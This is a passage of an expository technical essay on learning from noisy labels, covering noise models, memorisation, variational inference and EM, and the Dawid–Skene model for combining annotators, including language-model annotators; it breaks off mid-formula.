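# The Bayesian case for probabilistic graphical models and variational inference under label noise

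## Label noise, hidden true labels and the Bayesian argument

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. It learns from labelled examples, and some of the labels are wrong. Crowd workers guess, search engines match pictures to the wrong word, and specialists disagree about the same medical scan. *Image Classification with Deep Learning in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (Algan and Ulusoy, 2019) lists these sources and notes that attackers can also plant wrong labels. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

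One response to label noise is to treat the correct class as a hidden variable. The modeller specifies how the correct class depends on the input and how the recorded label depends on the correct class, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the correct class from the recorded label. Where the exact calculation takes too much computation, variational inference replaces it with an optimisation problem. Because the model explicitly includes labelling errors, it can treat a surprising label as an error, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to change its predictions to fit it. Whether this produces a better classifier depends on conditions that the short version of the argument leaves out.

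### Kinds of label noise

Here x is the input, y is its true label, and ỹ is its noisy label, the class recorded in the dataset, whether correct or not. Noise models differ in what the probability of a label error can depend on.

In the simplest model, symmetric noise, the chance that a label is wrong depends on neither the true class nor the example's features. Song and colleagues define it as keeping the true label with probability 1 − τ and changing it to each of the other c − 1 classes with probability τ/(c − 1), where τ is the noise rate and c is the number of classes. With ten classes and 40% noise, a dog is labeled as a frog about 4.4% of the time, and as a cat equally often. Some experimenters instead replace 40% of the labels with uniform random draws from all ten classes. On average, one draw in ten restores the correct label, so their "40% noise" means 36% wrong labels.

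Real labeling mistakes follow patterns. People confuse dogs with cats more often than with fish, and a handwritten 3 with an 8 more often than with a 5. Class-dependent noise models describe these patterns with a transition matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that the dataset records true class $i$ as class $j$. Each row sums to one. In the extreme case, called pair noise, every mislabeled example of a given class gets the same wrong label.

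A fixed transition matrix gives every photograph of a dog the same error probabilities. But a blurred photograph taken at dusk is surely mislabeled more often than a sharp one, and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives this as the reason to let the error probability depend on the input as well as the class. Under this instance-dependent noise, the matrix becomes a function T(x). This is more realistic but much harder to estimate, since in principle every input has its own matrix. When Song and colleagues wrote their survey, most methods assumed that the errors did not depend on the input.

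Label noise of any kind can be severe enough to destroy the information in a label. For two classes, let ρ₊(x) be the chance that a positive example carries a negative label, and ρ₋(x) the chance of the reverse. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two rates to sum to less than one at every x. This condition makes a positive label more probable for a true positive, where its probability is 1 − ρ₊(x), than for a true negative, where it is ρ₋(x). If the rates sum to one, the label has the same distribution whatever the true class is, and if they sum to more, a positive label is more probable for a true negative. When the two rates are equal, the condition requires each to be below one half.

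### Why flexible networks memorise wrong labels

Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the recorded label. The network computes one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − ỹ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and ỹ here is a vector with a one at the recorded class and zeros elsewhere.

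*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) traces memorisation to this difference between the network's predicted probabilities and the recorded label. As the network learns, the difference shrinks towards zero on correctly labelled examples but grows on wrongly labelled ones, because a network that has picked up the general pattern gives the wrong class a low probability. Eventually the wrong labels supply most of the gradient, and training fits them. When Liu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a ResNet-34 network first predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, and only later reproduced the wrong labels. They also proved that the same two phases occur without depth, in a linear classifier on two Gaussian clusters, provided that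 the clusters are tight enough and the number of dimensions is slightly below the number of examples.

Neural networks have the capacity to fit wrong labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an Inception network on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, which is about chance level. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and a thousand classes, training accuracy on random labels was 95.20% with no retuning. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, did not stop Inception from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10, though it did stop AlexNet, an older design.

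Memorising random labels takes longer than learning true ones. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, measured how many passes over the CIFAR-10 images a wide convolutional network needs before it fits 95% of its training labels. The number falls as the dataset grows and levels off at about 10 passes for true labels and about 35 for random ones. Fitting random labels also required wider networks as the training set grew, while networks of many widths could fit the true ones. The difference in speed helps explain why early stopping is a common defence against label noise, but someone has to choose the right moment to stop. The Bayesian proposal instead changes the objective itself.

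### A graph with a hidden node

A probabilistic graphical model represents a joint distribution as a graph. Each node is a variable whose distribution depends only on the nodes with arrows into it. In the basic graph for label noise, an arrow runs from the input x to the true label y, and another from y to the noisy label ỹ. The dataset contains x and ỹ but not y, so y is a latent variable. *Uncover the Ground-Truth Relations in Distant Supervision* (2019) uses this chain for text, where an automatic procedure assigns relation labels to groups of sentences and gets many of them wrong.

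The graph has no arrow from x to ỹ because the model assumes that the input affects the recorded label only through the true class. This is class-dependent noise. A model of instance-dependent noise adds the arrow. The classifier's weights, which govern the step from x to y, and the transition matrix, which governs the step from y to ỹ, are outside the row because all the examples share them.

Since y is hidden, the probability of a recorded label has to sum over every value that y could take:

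$$p(\tilde y=j\mid x)=\sum_{i} p(y=i\mid x)\,T_{ij}.$$

Training with plain cross-entropy is the special case in which T is the identity matrix, so it also uses a noise model, one in which every label is correct.

### Bayes' rule on a single label

Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and labels flip with probability 0.2 in either direction. The classifier gives a photograph probability 0.9 of being a dog, but the recorded label is cat.

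The classifier's output plays the part of the prior here: 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat, before anyone looks at the label. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded label under each possible truth, so 0.2 if the animal is a dog (an error) and 0.8 if it is a cat (no error). Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "a dog, mislabelled" and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for "a cat, correctly labelled". The sum of the two, 0.26, is the evidence, the total probability of seeing the label "cat" on this photograph. Dividing by it gives the posterior:

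$$p(\text{dog}\mid x,\tilde y=\text{cat})=\frac{0.18}{0.26}\approx 0.69.$$

The label lowers the probability of dog from 0.90 to 0.69, so dog is still more probable than cat. The classifier's initial odds are 9 to 1 for dog. The label is four times as probable on a cat as on a dog, so it divides those odds by four, which gives 9 to 4.

If the objective is the logarithm of the evidence, its derivative with respect to the dog logit is the posterior probability of dog minus the classifier's probability, or 0.69 − 0.90 = −0.21. Under ordinary cross-entropy, it is 0 − 0.90 = −0.90. The noise model therefore reduces the wrong label's effect on the logit to less than a quarter of what it would otherwise be, and the reduction is greater when the classifier is more confident in dog. When the classifier's probability is 0.99, the size of the derivative is 0.03 with the noise model and 0.99 without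 it. When the probability is 0.50, the sizes are 0.30 and 0.50. With the noise model, the derivative reaches its largest size, one third, when the classifier gives dog a probability of two thirds.

If the animal in the photograph really is a cat, the recorded label is correct and the classifier is confidently wrong, but every number above stays the same. The classifier receives the correction it needs at 0.21 of full strength when it should receive it at 0.90. The calculation uses only the classifier's output and the flip rate, so it can't determine from a single example whether the label or the classifier is wrong. The discount therefore helps only to the extent that the classifier's confident predictions are already right more often than wrong. That may not hold early in training or on an unusual group of inputs, and the discount then weakens the corrections to the classifier's own mistakes.

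The figure of 0.69 also depends on how the noise is distributed. With ten classes and the same 20% noise spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, a dog is labeled "cat" only 2.2% of the time. If the classifier gives dog 0.9 and cat the remaining 0.1, the posterior for dog falls to 0.20. The label is probably correct, because a random error would rarely have landed on the one other class that the classifier found plausible.

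### The evidence lower bound and expectation-maximisation

With one label and two classes, the evidence is a sum of two terms and needs no approximation. Exact computation becomes difficult when many hidden quantities interact. If each item can have any subset of a list of relations, the sum runs over every subset. If the hidden label is a sequence, such as the tags for the words in a sentence, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length, and *Deep learning from crowds* (2017) notes that the sum quickly becomes intractable. If the hidden variables are continuous, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no closed form.

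Variational inference gets round the sum by bringing in a distribution q(y) over the hidden label, which the modeller is free to choose. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) sets out the standard derivation. Multiply and divide by q inside the sum, so that the evidence becomes an average under q, and take logarithms:

$$\log p(\tilde y\mid x)=\log\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y,\tilde y\mid x)}{q(y)}\;\ge\;\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{p(y,\tilde y\mid x)}{q(y)}.$$

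The inequality is Jensen's. Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its logarithm is inside the sum and acts on one simple term at a time.

How much does the bound lose? Factor the joint probability as p(y | x, ỹ) p(ỹ | x) and substitute. The evidence does not depend on y, so it comes out of the sum, and

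$$\text{ELBO}(q)=\log p(\tilde y\mid x)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y)\,\|\,p(y\mid x,\tilde y)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far q is from the true posterior. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. For fixed model parameters, raising the ELBO by changing q is therefore equivalent to moving q towards the posterior. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) build their review of the field, *Variational Inference*, on this equivalence.

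For the photograph with the label "cat", the log evidence is log 0.26 = −1.347. Different choices of q give different bounds:

| q(dog) | What the choice amounts to | ELBO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | the exact posterior | −1.347 | 0 |
| 0.50 | an even split | −1.427 | 0.080 |
| 0.90 | the classifier's output, with the label ignored | −1.471 | 0.124 |
| 0.00 | the recorded label taken at face value | −2.526 | 1.179 |

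In the bottom row, q puts all its probability on the recorded class, and the ELBO reduces to log 0.1, the logarithm of the classifier's probability for that class, plus the constant log 0.8. Apart from the constant, this is the ordinary cross-entropy objective. Plain training therefore optimises a lower bound on the evidence of the noise model, but the bound is very loose in this example.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the case in which q is exact. The E step sets q to the posterior under the current parameters, which closes the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence. The M step then changes the parameters to raise the ELBO with q fixed. For the photograph, the M step trains the classifier on a soft target, 0.69 dog and 0.31 cat, in place of the hard label. *Enhancing a Risk Model by Adding Transient Statistical Factors* (2026), a finance paper, includes a proof that EM never lowers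 the likelihood. After the M step, the log evidence is at least the new ELBO, which is at least the old ELBO, which equalled the old log evidence because q was exact. The proof does not guarantee that EM reaches the global maximum.

Neal and Hinton's *A View of the EM Algorithm* (1998) showed that both steps maximise the same function, the E step over q and the M step over the parameters. Partial steps are therefore valid, such as updating q for a single example at a time. Neural networks require partial steps, because no formula gives the best weights for a set of soft targets. The shared function also explains why two approaches that look different have the same objective. Some researchers run EM over hidden labels, while others add a layer that multiplies the network's output by T and train everything together by gradient descent. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Noise Modeling Network*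 (2020) proves that its own noise layer and the EM algorithm optimise the same likelihood. The gradients also agree in the photograph example, where the soft target of the M step and the derivative of the log evidence both give a pull of 0.21.

*Indirect Variational Inference* (2026) warns that the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood can be substantial when q has to come from a restricted family such as the Gaussians. This gap can affect the learned parameters as well as the approximate posterior. The parameters are trained by maximising the ELBO, so training can favour parameters whose posterior is easy to approximate, even if they explain the data less well. Blei and colleagues note that variational inference generally underestimates the variance of the posterior, which here would mean too much certainty about which labels are wrong.

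### Why the posterior predictive is optimal

So far the case for Bayes' rule is that it discounts suspicious labels by a sensible-looking amount. A much stronger statement is available. Let θ collect everything that the examples share, the classifier's weights and the transition matrix together. Suppose that θ really comes from the prior p(θ), that the dataset D of inputs and noisy labels then comes from the likelihood p(D | θ), and that a new input x* arrives with a true label y* from the same process. A forecaster who has seen D and x* announces a distribution r over the classes and pays the log loss, −log r(y*). The posterior predictive distribution averages the classifier over everything that θ might be, weighted by its posterior probability:

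$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

No forecast has a lower expected log loss than this one.

The proof takes a few lines. Hold D and x* fixed. Under the assumptions, the distribution of y* given what the forecaster has seen is p(y* | x*, D), which I abbreviate to p below. The expected loss of announcing r is then

$$-\sum_{y}p(y)\log r(y)=-\sum_{y}p(y)\log p(y)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r).$$

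The first term on the right does not depend on r. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when r = p. The posterior predictive is therefore the best forecast for every possible dataset and every new input, and so also on average.

Earlier papers present this result in several forms. Bolik and Hofmann (2024), in *Optimality of Right-Invariant Priors*, state it for general parametric models. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) uses the same derivation to train a network, which learns to approximate the posterior predictive by minimising log loss over many datasets drawn from a prior. Aslan (2006), in *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities*, credits Aitchison with the finite-sample comparison that matters most in practice, which shows that for a fixed prior, any forecast that plugs in a single estimate of θ does worse on average than the Bayes predictive.

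The proof assumes little about D, so it still holds when D contains only noisy labels and the loss concerns the true label y*. We can check this on the photograph by forecasting its hidden label. After the label "cat" appears, forecasting dog with the posterior probability of 0.69 gives an expected loss of 0.617. Keeping the classifier's 0.90 gives 0.781. Trusting the label at its face reliability, and so giving dog only 0.20, gives 1.183.

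The guarantee is an average over the prior and does not cover the worst case. If the prior puts almost no probability near the actual θ, the posterior predictive can do badly without contradicting the theorem. For this reason, Bolik and Hofmann look for predictions that minimise the worst-case loss. They remark that it is often hard to choose a meaningful prior over anything more complex than a location variable, and the weights of a neural network are much more complex.

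### Uncertainty about labels and uncertainty about weights

The theorem averages over each training example's hidden label and over the weights, which all the examples share. EM and the noise layer sum over the labels but estimate a single best value of the weights, so they are Bayesian only about the labels. Using a single value instead of averaging over the weights makes a large difference when the network is flexible.

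Suppose 200 of 1,000 training images in two classes have flipped labels, and the model uses the correct flip rate of 0.2. A network that is certain of the true class on every image assigns probability 0.8 to the 800 correct labels and 0.2 to the 200 wrong ones. A network that has memorised the recorded labels assigns 0.8 to all 1,000. The second network has the higher likelihood, by a factor of four for each wrong label, even though the noise model is correct. A correct noise model therefore weakens the pull towards memorisation but does not make memorisation a worse solution. When a method of this type resists noise in practice, early stopping or a slow optimiser may be part of the reason.

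A prior over the weights can make the posterior favour the network that predicts the true labels over the one that reproduces the given labels. Roughly, the prior must lower a network's probability by more than a factor of four for each arbitrary exception to the general pattern. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior, but the Inception results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that it does not reliably penalise exceptions this strongly.

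Averaging over weights also matters on inputs outside the training set. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different random starting points on the same random labels. The networks converged to nearly identical predictions on the training images, but on unseen images they grew more confident and disagreed more. Using only one of these networks means accepting its arbitrary guesses, whereas an average over all 20 would be less confident where they disagree. However, the 20 training runs are not draws from a posterior, and purely random labels are an extreme case.

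In small, well-behaved models with enough data, the choice between plug-in and Bayes predictive densities hardly matters. Aslan shows that the two share the same leading error term, p/(2n) for p parameters and n observations, and differ only at order 1/n². That expansion assumes many more observations than parameters, but modern networks often have more parameters than observations. Song and colleagues also caution that the older Bayesian methods for noisy labels, which treat more quantities as unknown, may make overfitting worse because they add parameters.

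### Four conditions

The route from a hidden label to a better classifier needs four things to hold.

The noise model has to be correct. In the running example, a flip rate of 0.05 instead of 0.2 would lower the posterior for dog from 0.69 to 0.32, making the recorded label more probable. A rate of 0.4 would raise the posterior for dog to 0.86. The optimality theorem assumes that the data come from the model, and under a wrong noise model even unlimited data can lead to the wrong classifier. Algan and Ulusoy say that the performance of noise-modelling methods in general depends heavily on an accurate estimate of the noise.

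The unknowns also have to be identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would single out one value, or else a sound prior has to determine them. Noisy labels alone may not make them identifiable, since different pairings of a classifier with a transition matrix can give the same distribution of recorded labels. The theorem still holds in that case because it does not require identifiability, but the choice between those pairings then depends on the prior, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

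The theorem applies to the exact posterior predictive, so its guarantee depends on accurate inference. Practitioners usually have a restricted q and one setting of the weights, found by an optimiser that may have stopped at a local maximum. Each of these approximations weakens the guarantee. We cannot tell by how much from the ELBO alone, because the size of the gap depends on the log evidence, which is intractable.

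Finally, the result has to be a better classifier, as measured on new inputs with correct labels. A higher ELBO doesn't guarantee this, nor does a more accurate guess at which training labels are wrong. Even a perfect noise model may not improve accuracy. With symmetric flips at 0.2, a network trained by plain cross-entropy on unlimited data would give the photograph probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for the label "dog". This is lower than the 0.9 probability that the animal is a dog, but the network still picks the right class. A noise model can improve accuracy when the error rates are unequal. If 30% of dogs are labelled "cat" and no cats are labelled "dog", a photograph that shows a dog with probability 0.6 gets the label "dog" with probability only 0.42. Plain training then picks cat, while a correct noise model picks dog.

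## The Dawid–Skene model for several annotators per item

The photograph example assumed a known flip rate of 0.2. In a real dataset, the error rates are unknown, and one label per photograph leaves little to estimate them from. When several people label the same items, their disagreements can be used to estimate how often each of them is wrong. The statisticians Dawid and Skene built a model on this idea in 1979, and researchers still use it to combine labels from crowds, panels of specialists and, lately, language models.

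### The 1979 model

Dawid and Skene's data came from five anaesthetists, who used a four-point scale to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery. According to CRAN's *Package {rater}*, the anaesthetists worked from a standard form for each patient, and one rated every form three times, several weeks apart. This gives seven ratings per patient and 315 in all, but the data don't include the correct rating for any patient.

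Let ỹ_ij be the label that annotator j gives to item i, and let y_i be the item's true class. A share π_k of the items belongs to class k. Each annotator j has a separate transition matrix $T^{(j)}$, which this literature calls a confusion matrix. The model therefore distinguishes a pessimistic anaesthetist from an optimistic one who makes the same number of mistakes in the opposite direction.

The model also assumes conditional independence: among items of the same true class, knowing one annotator's label tells you nothing about another's. The probability of all the labels on an item is then a product over annotators, and summing over the hidden class gives the likelihood:

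$$p(\tilde y\mid \pi,T)=\prod_i\sum_k \pi_k\prod_j T^{(j)}_{k,\tilde y_{ij}}.$$

Dawid and Skene maximised it with EM. The E step applies Bayes' rule to each item, using the current estimates:

$$\mu_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_j T^{(j)}_{k,\tilde y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m\prod_j T^{(j)}_{m,\tilde y_{ij}}}.$$

The M step re-estimates the parameters by counting, with each item split between the classes in proportion to μ:

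$$T^{(j)}_{kl}=\frac{\sum_i \mu_{ik}\,\mathbf 1[\tilde y_{ij}=l]}{\sum_i\mu_{ik}},\qquad \pi_k=\frac1n\sum_i\mu_{ik}.$$

If the true classes were known, every μ would be 0 or 1 and the formula for T would give an ordinary table of each annotator's mistakes. When an annotator rates an item more than once, each rating adds a factor to the E step and a count to the M step. A common starting value for μ is the share of votes each class received.

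In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) refitted the model to the anaesthetists' ratings using Bayesian methods. They estimate that about 38% of the patients belong in category 1, 41% in category 2, 14% in category 3 and 8% in category 4. The anaesthetist who rated the forms three times gives a category 1 patient the right rating with probability 0.86 and a rating of 2 with probability 0.10. For 40 of the 45 patients, almost all the posterior probability is on a single category.

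Some of that certainty comes from the independence assumption. The model treats one anaesthetist's three ratings of a form as three independent pieces of evidence, but someone who misjudges a form once may well misjudge it the same way a few weeks later.

### One good annotator against two poor ones

Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, equally common. An annotator with accuracy 0.9 says "1", and two annotators with accuracy 0.6 say "0". If the true class is 1, the probability of these labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is 0, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The posterior probability of class 1 is

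$$\frac{0.144}{0.144+0.036}=0.8,$$

so the model chooses 1 where a majority vote chooses 0.

The expert's label multiplies the odds for class 1 by nine, and each of the weaker labels divides them by 1.5. Six such annotators would all have to say "0" to outweigh the expert. With these three annotators, the model's choice always matches the expert's label and is right 90% of the time, while the majority vote is right 79% of the time. The posterior also depends on the class frequencies. If only one item in ten belonged to class 1, the same three labels would give class 1 a posterior probability of 0.31.

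Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, derive the general rule for two classes. They describe each annotator by a sensitivity, the probability of labelling a true 1 as "1", and a specificity, the probability of labelling a true 0 as "0". The posterior log odds are a constant plus a weighted sum of the labels. Each annotator's weight is logit(sensitivity) + logit(specificity), where logit(a) = log(a/(1 − a)). An annotator who guesses has weight zero. One who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so a "1" from that person is evidence for class 0.

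### Estimating accuracy from agreement

These weights depend on the annotators' accuracies, which we can't measure directly because we have no true labels. With three annotators, we can work out the accuracies from how often each pair agrees.

Suppose for now that each annotator is equally accurate on both classes. Write the classes and labels as +1 and −1, and let s_j = 2a_j − 1, where a_j is annotator j's accuracy. A perfect annotator has s = 1, and a guesser has s = 0. The product of two annotators' labels on an item is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. If their errors are independent, its average over many items is c_jk = s_j s_k. Three annotators give three such averages and three unknowns, and the solution is

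$$s_1^2=\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

In the example, the expert agrees with each weaker annotator on 58% of items, and the two weaker annotators agree with each other on 52%. The averages are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The formula gives s₁² = 0.64, so s₁ = 0.8 and the expert's accuracy is 0.9.

The square root could also be −0.8. The annotators would then have accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, and the two classes would be swapped. Both solutions predict the same labels, so unlabelled data can never separate them. Two annotators are too few to narrow the answer to these two solutions, because they provide one average for two unknowns. Without other information, the minimum is therefore three labels per item, which is what the CIFAR-N dataset has for each photograph. A dataset with one label per example always needs other information.

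The result extends to unequal error rates and more classes. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, set out the conditions, which come from theorems by Kruskal (1977) and by Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009):

- The three annotators' labels are independent given the true class.
- Every class has positive probability.
- The confusion matrices satisfy k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2K + 2. Here K is the number of classes, and k_j is the Kruskal rank of annotator j's matrix, the largest number r such that any r of its rows are linearly independent.

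The distribution of the labels then determines the class frequencies and all three confusion matrices, up to a shared permutation of the class names. An anchoring rule fixes the names, and it can be as weak as assuming that one chosen annotator says "1" more often on true 1s than on true 0s.

With two classes, a confusion matrix has rank 2 if the annotator's labels depend on the true class at all, so three informative annotators give 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, exactly the total required. If one of them guesses, that annotator's matrix has rank 1 and the condition fails. With three classes, the total has to reach 8, but three annotators who can only answer yes or no give at most 6.

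All this assumes unlimited data. In the example, c₂₃ is only 0.04, and its standard error is about 1/√n for n items. With 100 items, that is 0.1, so the estimated denominator could easily be zero or negative. With 10,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.01.

### Priors, variational updates and a classifier

EM gives a single estimate of each confusion matrix, and Pullin and colleagues note that many of the entries are exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's own results. If the estimated probability that an annotator rates a category 4 patient as 2 is zero, one rating of 2 from that annotator rules out category 4 for the patient, whatever the other annotators report. An estimate of zero can easily arise by chance when only three or four patients belong in the category.

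Bayesian versions put a Dirichlet prior on each row of each matrix, which acts like a set of imaginary earlier ratings. Pullin and colleagues' default prior is equivalent to about eight ratings per row with an accuracy of 0.6. It keeps the estimates away from 0 and 1, and because it makes correct ratings more likely than any one mistake, it also favours the intended class names over swapped ones. Pullin and colleagues compared the full model with a restricted version in which an annotator who errs is equally likely to choose any wrong category. On a leave-one-out measure of predictive accuracy, where higher is better, the full model scored −234.0 and the restricted one −245.7, with a standard error of 3.2 on the difference, although their text describes the preference the other way round. The full model's better score makes sense because the anaesthetists' most common errors were off by one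 point on the scale.

Pullin and colleagues sample from the posterior. Variational inference instead chooses a q in which the hidden labels are independent of the matrices, and raises the ELBO by updating each part in turn. For the matrices, the best q is again a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters are the prior's plus the soft counts from the M step. Raykar and colleagues compute the two-class version of this from their EM output and call it a crude approximation to the posterior. For the labels, the update resembles the E step but uses average logarithms in place of the logarithms of point estimates:

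$$\mu_{ik}\propto\exp\Big(\mathbb E_q[\log\pi_k]+\sum_j\mathbb E_q\big[\log T^{(j)}_{k,\tilde y_{ij}}\big]\Big).$$

The averages have a closed form, so each update takes little computation, but the result is overconfident about annotators who have labelled few items. Suppose q gives an annotator's accuracy on each class a Beta(9, 1) distribution, which has mean 0.9 and is equivalent to about ten observations. With exact averaging, a label of 1 from this annotator multiplies the odds for class 1 by 9, but the variational update multiplies them by about 15. With a Beta(90, 10) distribution, equivalent to ten times as many observations, the variational factor is 9.4. Crowdsourced data often have many annotators with few labels each. In one collection that Raykar and colleagues used, with 800 tasks and 164 annotators, 94% of the possible labels were missing.

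So far, the model has produced cleaner labels but no classifier. Raykar and colleagues add one by replacing the class frequency π with a prediction p_i from the item's features, made by logistic regression. In the E step, the posterior for class 1 becomes

$$\mu_i=\frac{a_i\,p_i}{a_i\,p_i+b_i(1-p_i)},$$

where a_i and b_i are the probabilities of the item's labels if the true class is 1 or 0. The M step fits the classifier to these soft targets, and its gradient depends on μ_i − p_i, the same posterior-minus-prediction difference as in the photograph example. The features now help to judge the annotators, because someone whose labels fit no learnable pattern gets a low estimated accuracy.

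Raykar and colleagues tested this on 2,115 mammogram regions with labels confirmed by biopsy. They simulated five radiologists, two good and three poor, with sensitivities from 0.55 to 0.90. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malignant case above a random benign one. On the training set, the joint method reached 0.913, against 0.882 for a classifier trained on majority votes and 0.915 for one trained on the biopsy results. In an experiment comparing the joint method with inferring the labels first and then training the classifier, the joint method had an AUC of 0.905 and the two-step method 0.884.

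These simulated radiologists made errors exactly as the model assumes, so the experiment tests the inference but not the noise model. A second experiment used real labels from four radiologists on breast MRI scans of 75 lesions, again with biopsies. In leave-one-out tests, the AUC was 0.879 for the joint method, 0.828 for majority voting and 0.909 for training on the biopsy results. The joint method beat majority voting by 0.051, but with only 28 malignant lesions, the standard error of a single AUC of this size is about 0.045.

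The model's advantage over majority voting depends on the annotators. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports that Dawid–Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting at recovering true labels. The advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points without adversarial annotators and grew to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. A confusion matrix can correct for errors that lean in one direction, which a majority vote can't do.

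### When annotators copy each other

Raykar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that conditional independence "is not true in general". Nearly every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer, so their labels agree more on such cases than their average accuracies would predict. Shared training and looking at a colleague's answer have a similar effect.

The three annotators from the earlier example show how much damage this can do. The expert has accuracy 0.9, and B and C each have accuracy 0.6. Now let C sometimes copy B's label and otherwise label independently, with the same accuracy as before. C is still right 60% of the time and still agrees with the expert on 58% of items. Only the agreement between B and C changes. The agreement formula then gives these accuracies:

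| How often C copies B | Estimated accuracy of the expert | Estimated accuracy of B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| One item in eight | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Half the items | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Every item | 0.58 | 1.00 |

When C copies one item in eight, the model's estimates no longer distinguish the expert from the other two annotators. When C copies every item, the model assigns perfect accuracy to B and C and an accuracy little better than chance to the expert. The inferred labels are then B's labels, which are right 60% of the time, but the model gives them a probability of 1. A majority vote would be right equally often without assigning a probability of 1 to its labels.

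If the two classes are equally common, the fitted model reproduces the frequency of every pattern of three labels exactly in all four rows of the table. The likelihood is as high as it can be, so the fit does not reveal the copying, and more items only make the estimates more precise. The model's hidden variable now represents whatever B and C share instead of the true class.

Egami and Shin explain the lack of warning by counting degrees of freedom. Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, whose frequencies have seven degrees of freedom. The two-class model has seven parameters (two error rates for each annotator and one class frequency), so no degrees of freedom remain to test it. Four annotators give 15 degrees of freedom and nine parameters, which leaves six restrictions to check against the data. Failing this test is evidence against independence, but Egami and Shin stress that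 passing doesn't establish it, because some kinds of shared error can satisfy the restrictions.

### Labels from several language models

Language models have made additional labels very cheap, and the Dawid–Skene model is an obvious way to combine them. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests treating each model, or each version of a prompt, as a separate rater with its own confusion matrix. *WISE* (2025) applies the approach to several models in a debate and assumes that their answers are independent given the truth. That assumption is hard to justify in a debate, which is meant to pass information between the participants. Two prompts to one model also closely resemble B and C above, since the same weights produce both labels.

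Different models can also make the same errors. Egami and Shin attribute this to overlapping training data and shared prompts. They cite Kim and colleagues (2025) and Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) on errors that stay correlated after conditioning on the true label.

Some researchers have even fewer labels than the identification result requires. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) fits Dawid–Skene to the outputs of two language models and assumes they are independent. With two classes, this would mean estimating five parameters from three degrees of freedom. The study therefore starts EM from 400 human labels and adds a prior that favours correct answers. This is a reasonable remedy, but the starting point and the prior then determine which of the parameter values with the same likelihood is selected.

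*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which used four AI readers to classify administrative texts, notes that without reference labels, a model of this kind "recovers at best the readers' consensus". A tendency that all the sources share can also distort the estimated class frequencies. In *Weakly Supervised Quantum Error Mitigation*, Tousi and DeSouza (2026) combined 16 automatic rules for spotting corrupted measurements on quantum computers. They found that when the rules collectively reported too many errors, the Dawid–Skene probabilities were biased however well EM converged, so they rescaled the probabilities using a small held-out set with known answers.

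Language models that grade quality raise a separate problem, because quality may not come in classes. The Dawid–Skene model assigns each item to one of the rating categories, and *AGORA* (2026) proves that if quality is continuous, some error remains however many items there are. This error arises because the model misspecifies the hidden variable, and it occurs even if the judges err independently.

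Egami and Shin's own method, from August 2026, weakens the independence assumption. It requires three or more imperfect labels to be independent given the true class and the item's observed features, such as its length, its language or an embedding of its text. Each annotator's confusion matrix becomes a function of those features, as in instance-dependent noise. If every model makes more errors on long texts, that no longer violates the assumption, as long as length is among the features. A shared cause of error that the features don't capture still violates it. The other conditions for identification must hold at each value of the features.

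The method is for social scientists who want to use the labels in a regression, so its target is a regression coefficient and not a classifier. After estimating the error rates, it converts each label into a number whose average equals the true label:

$$M_j=\frac{\tilde y_j-r_{j0}}{r_{j1}-r_{j0}},$$

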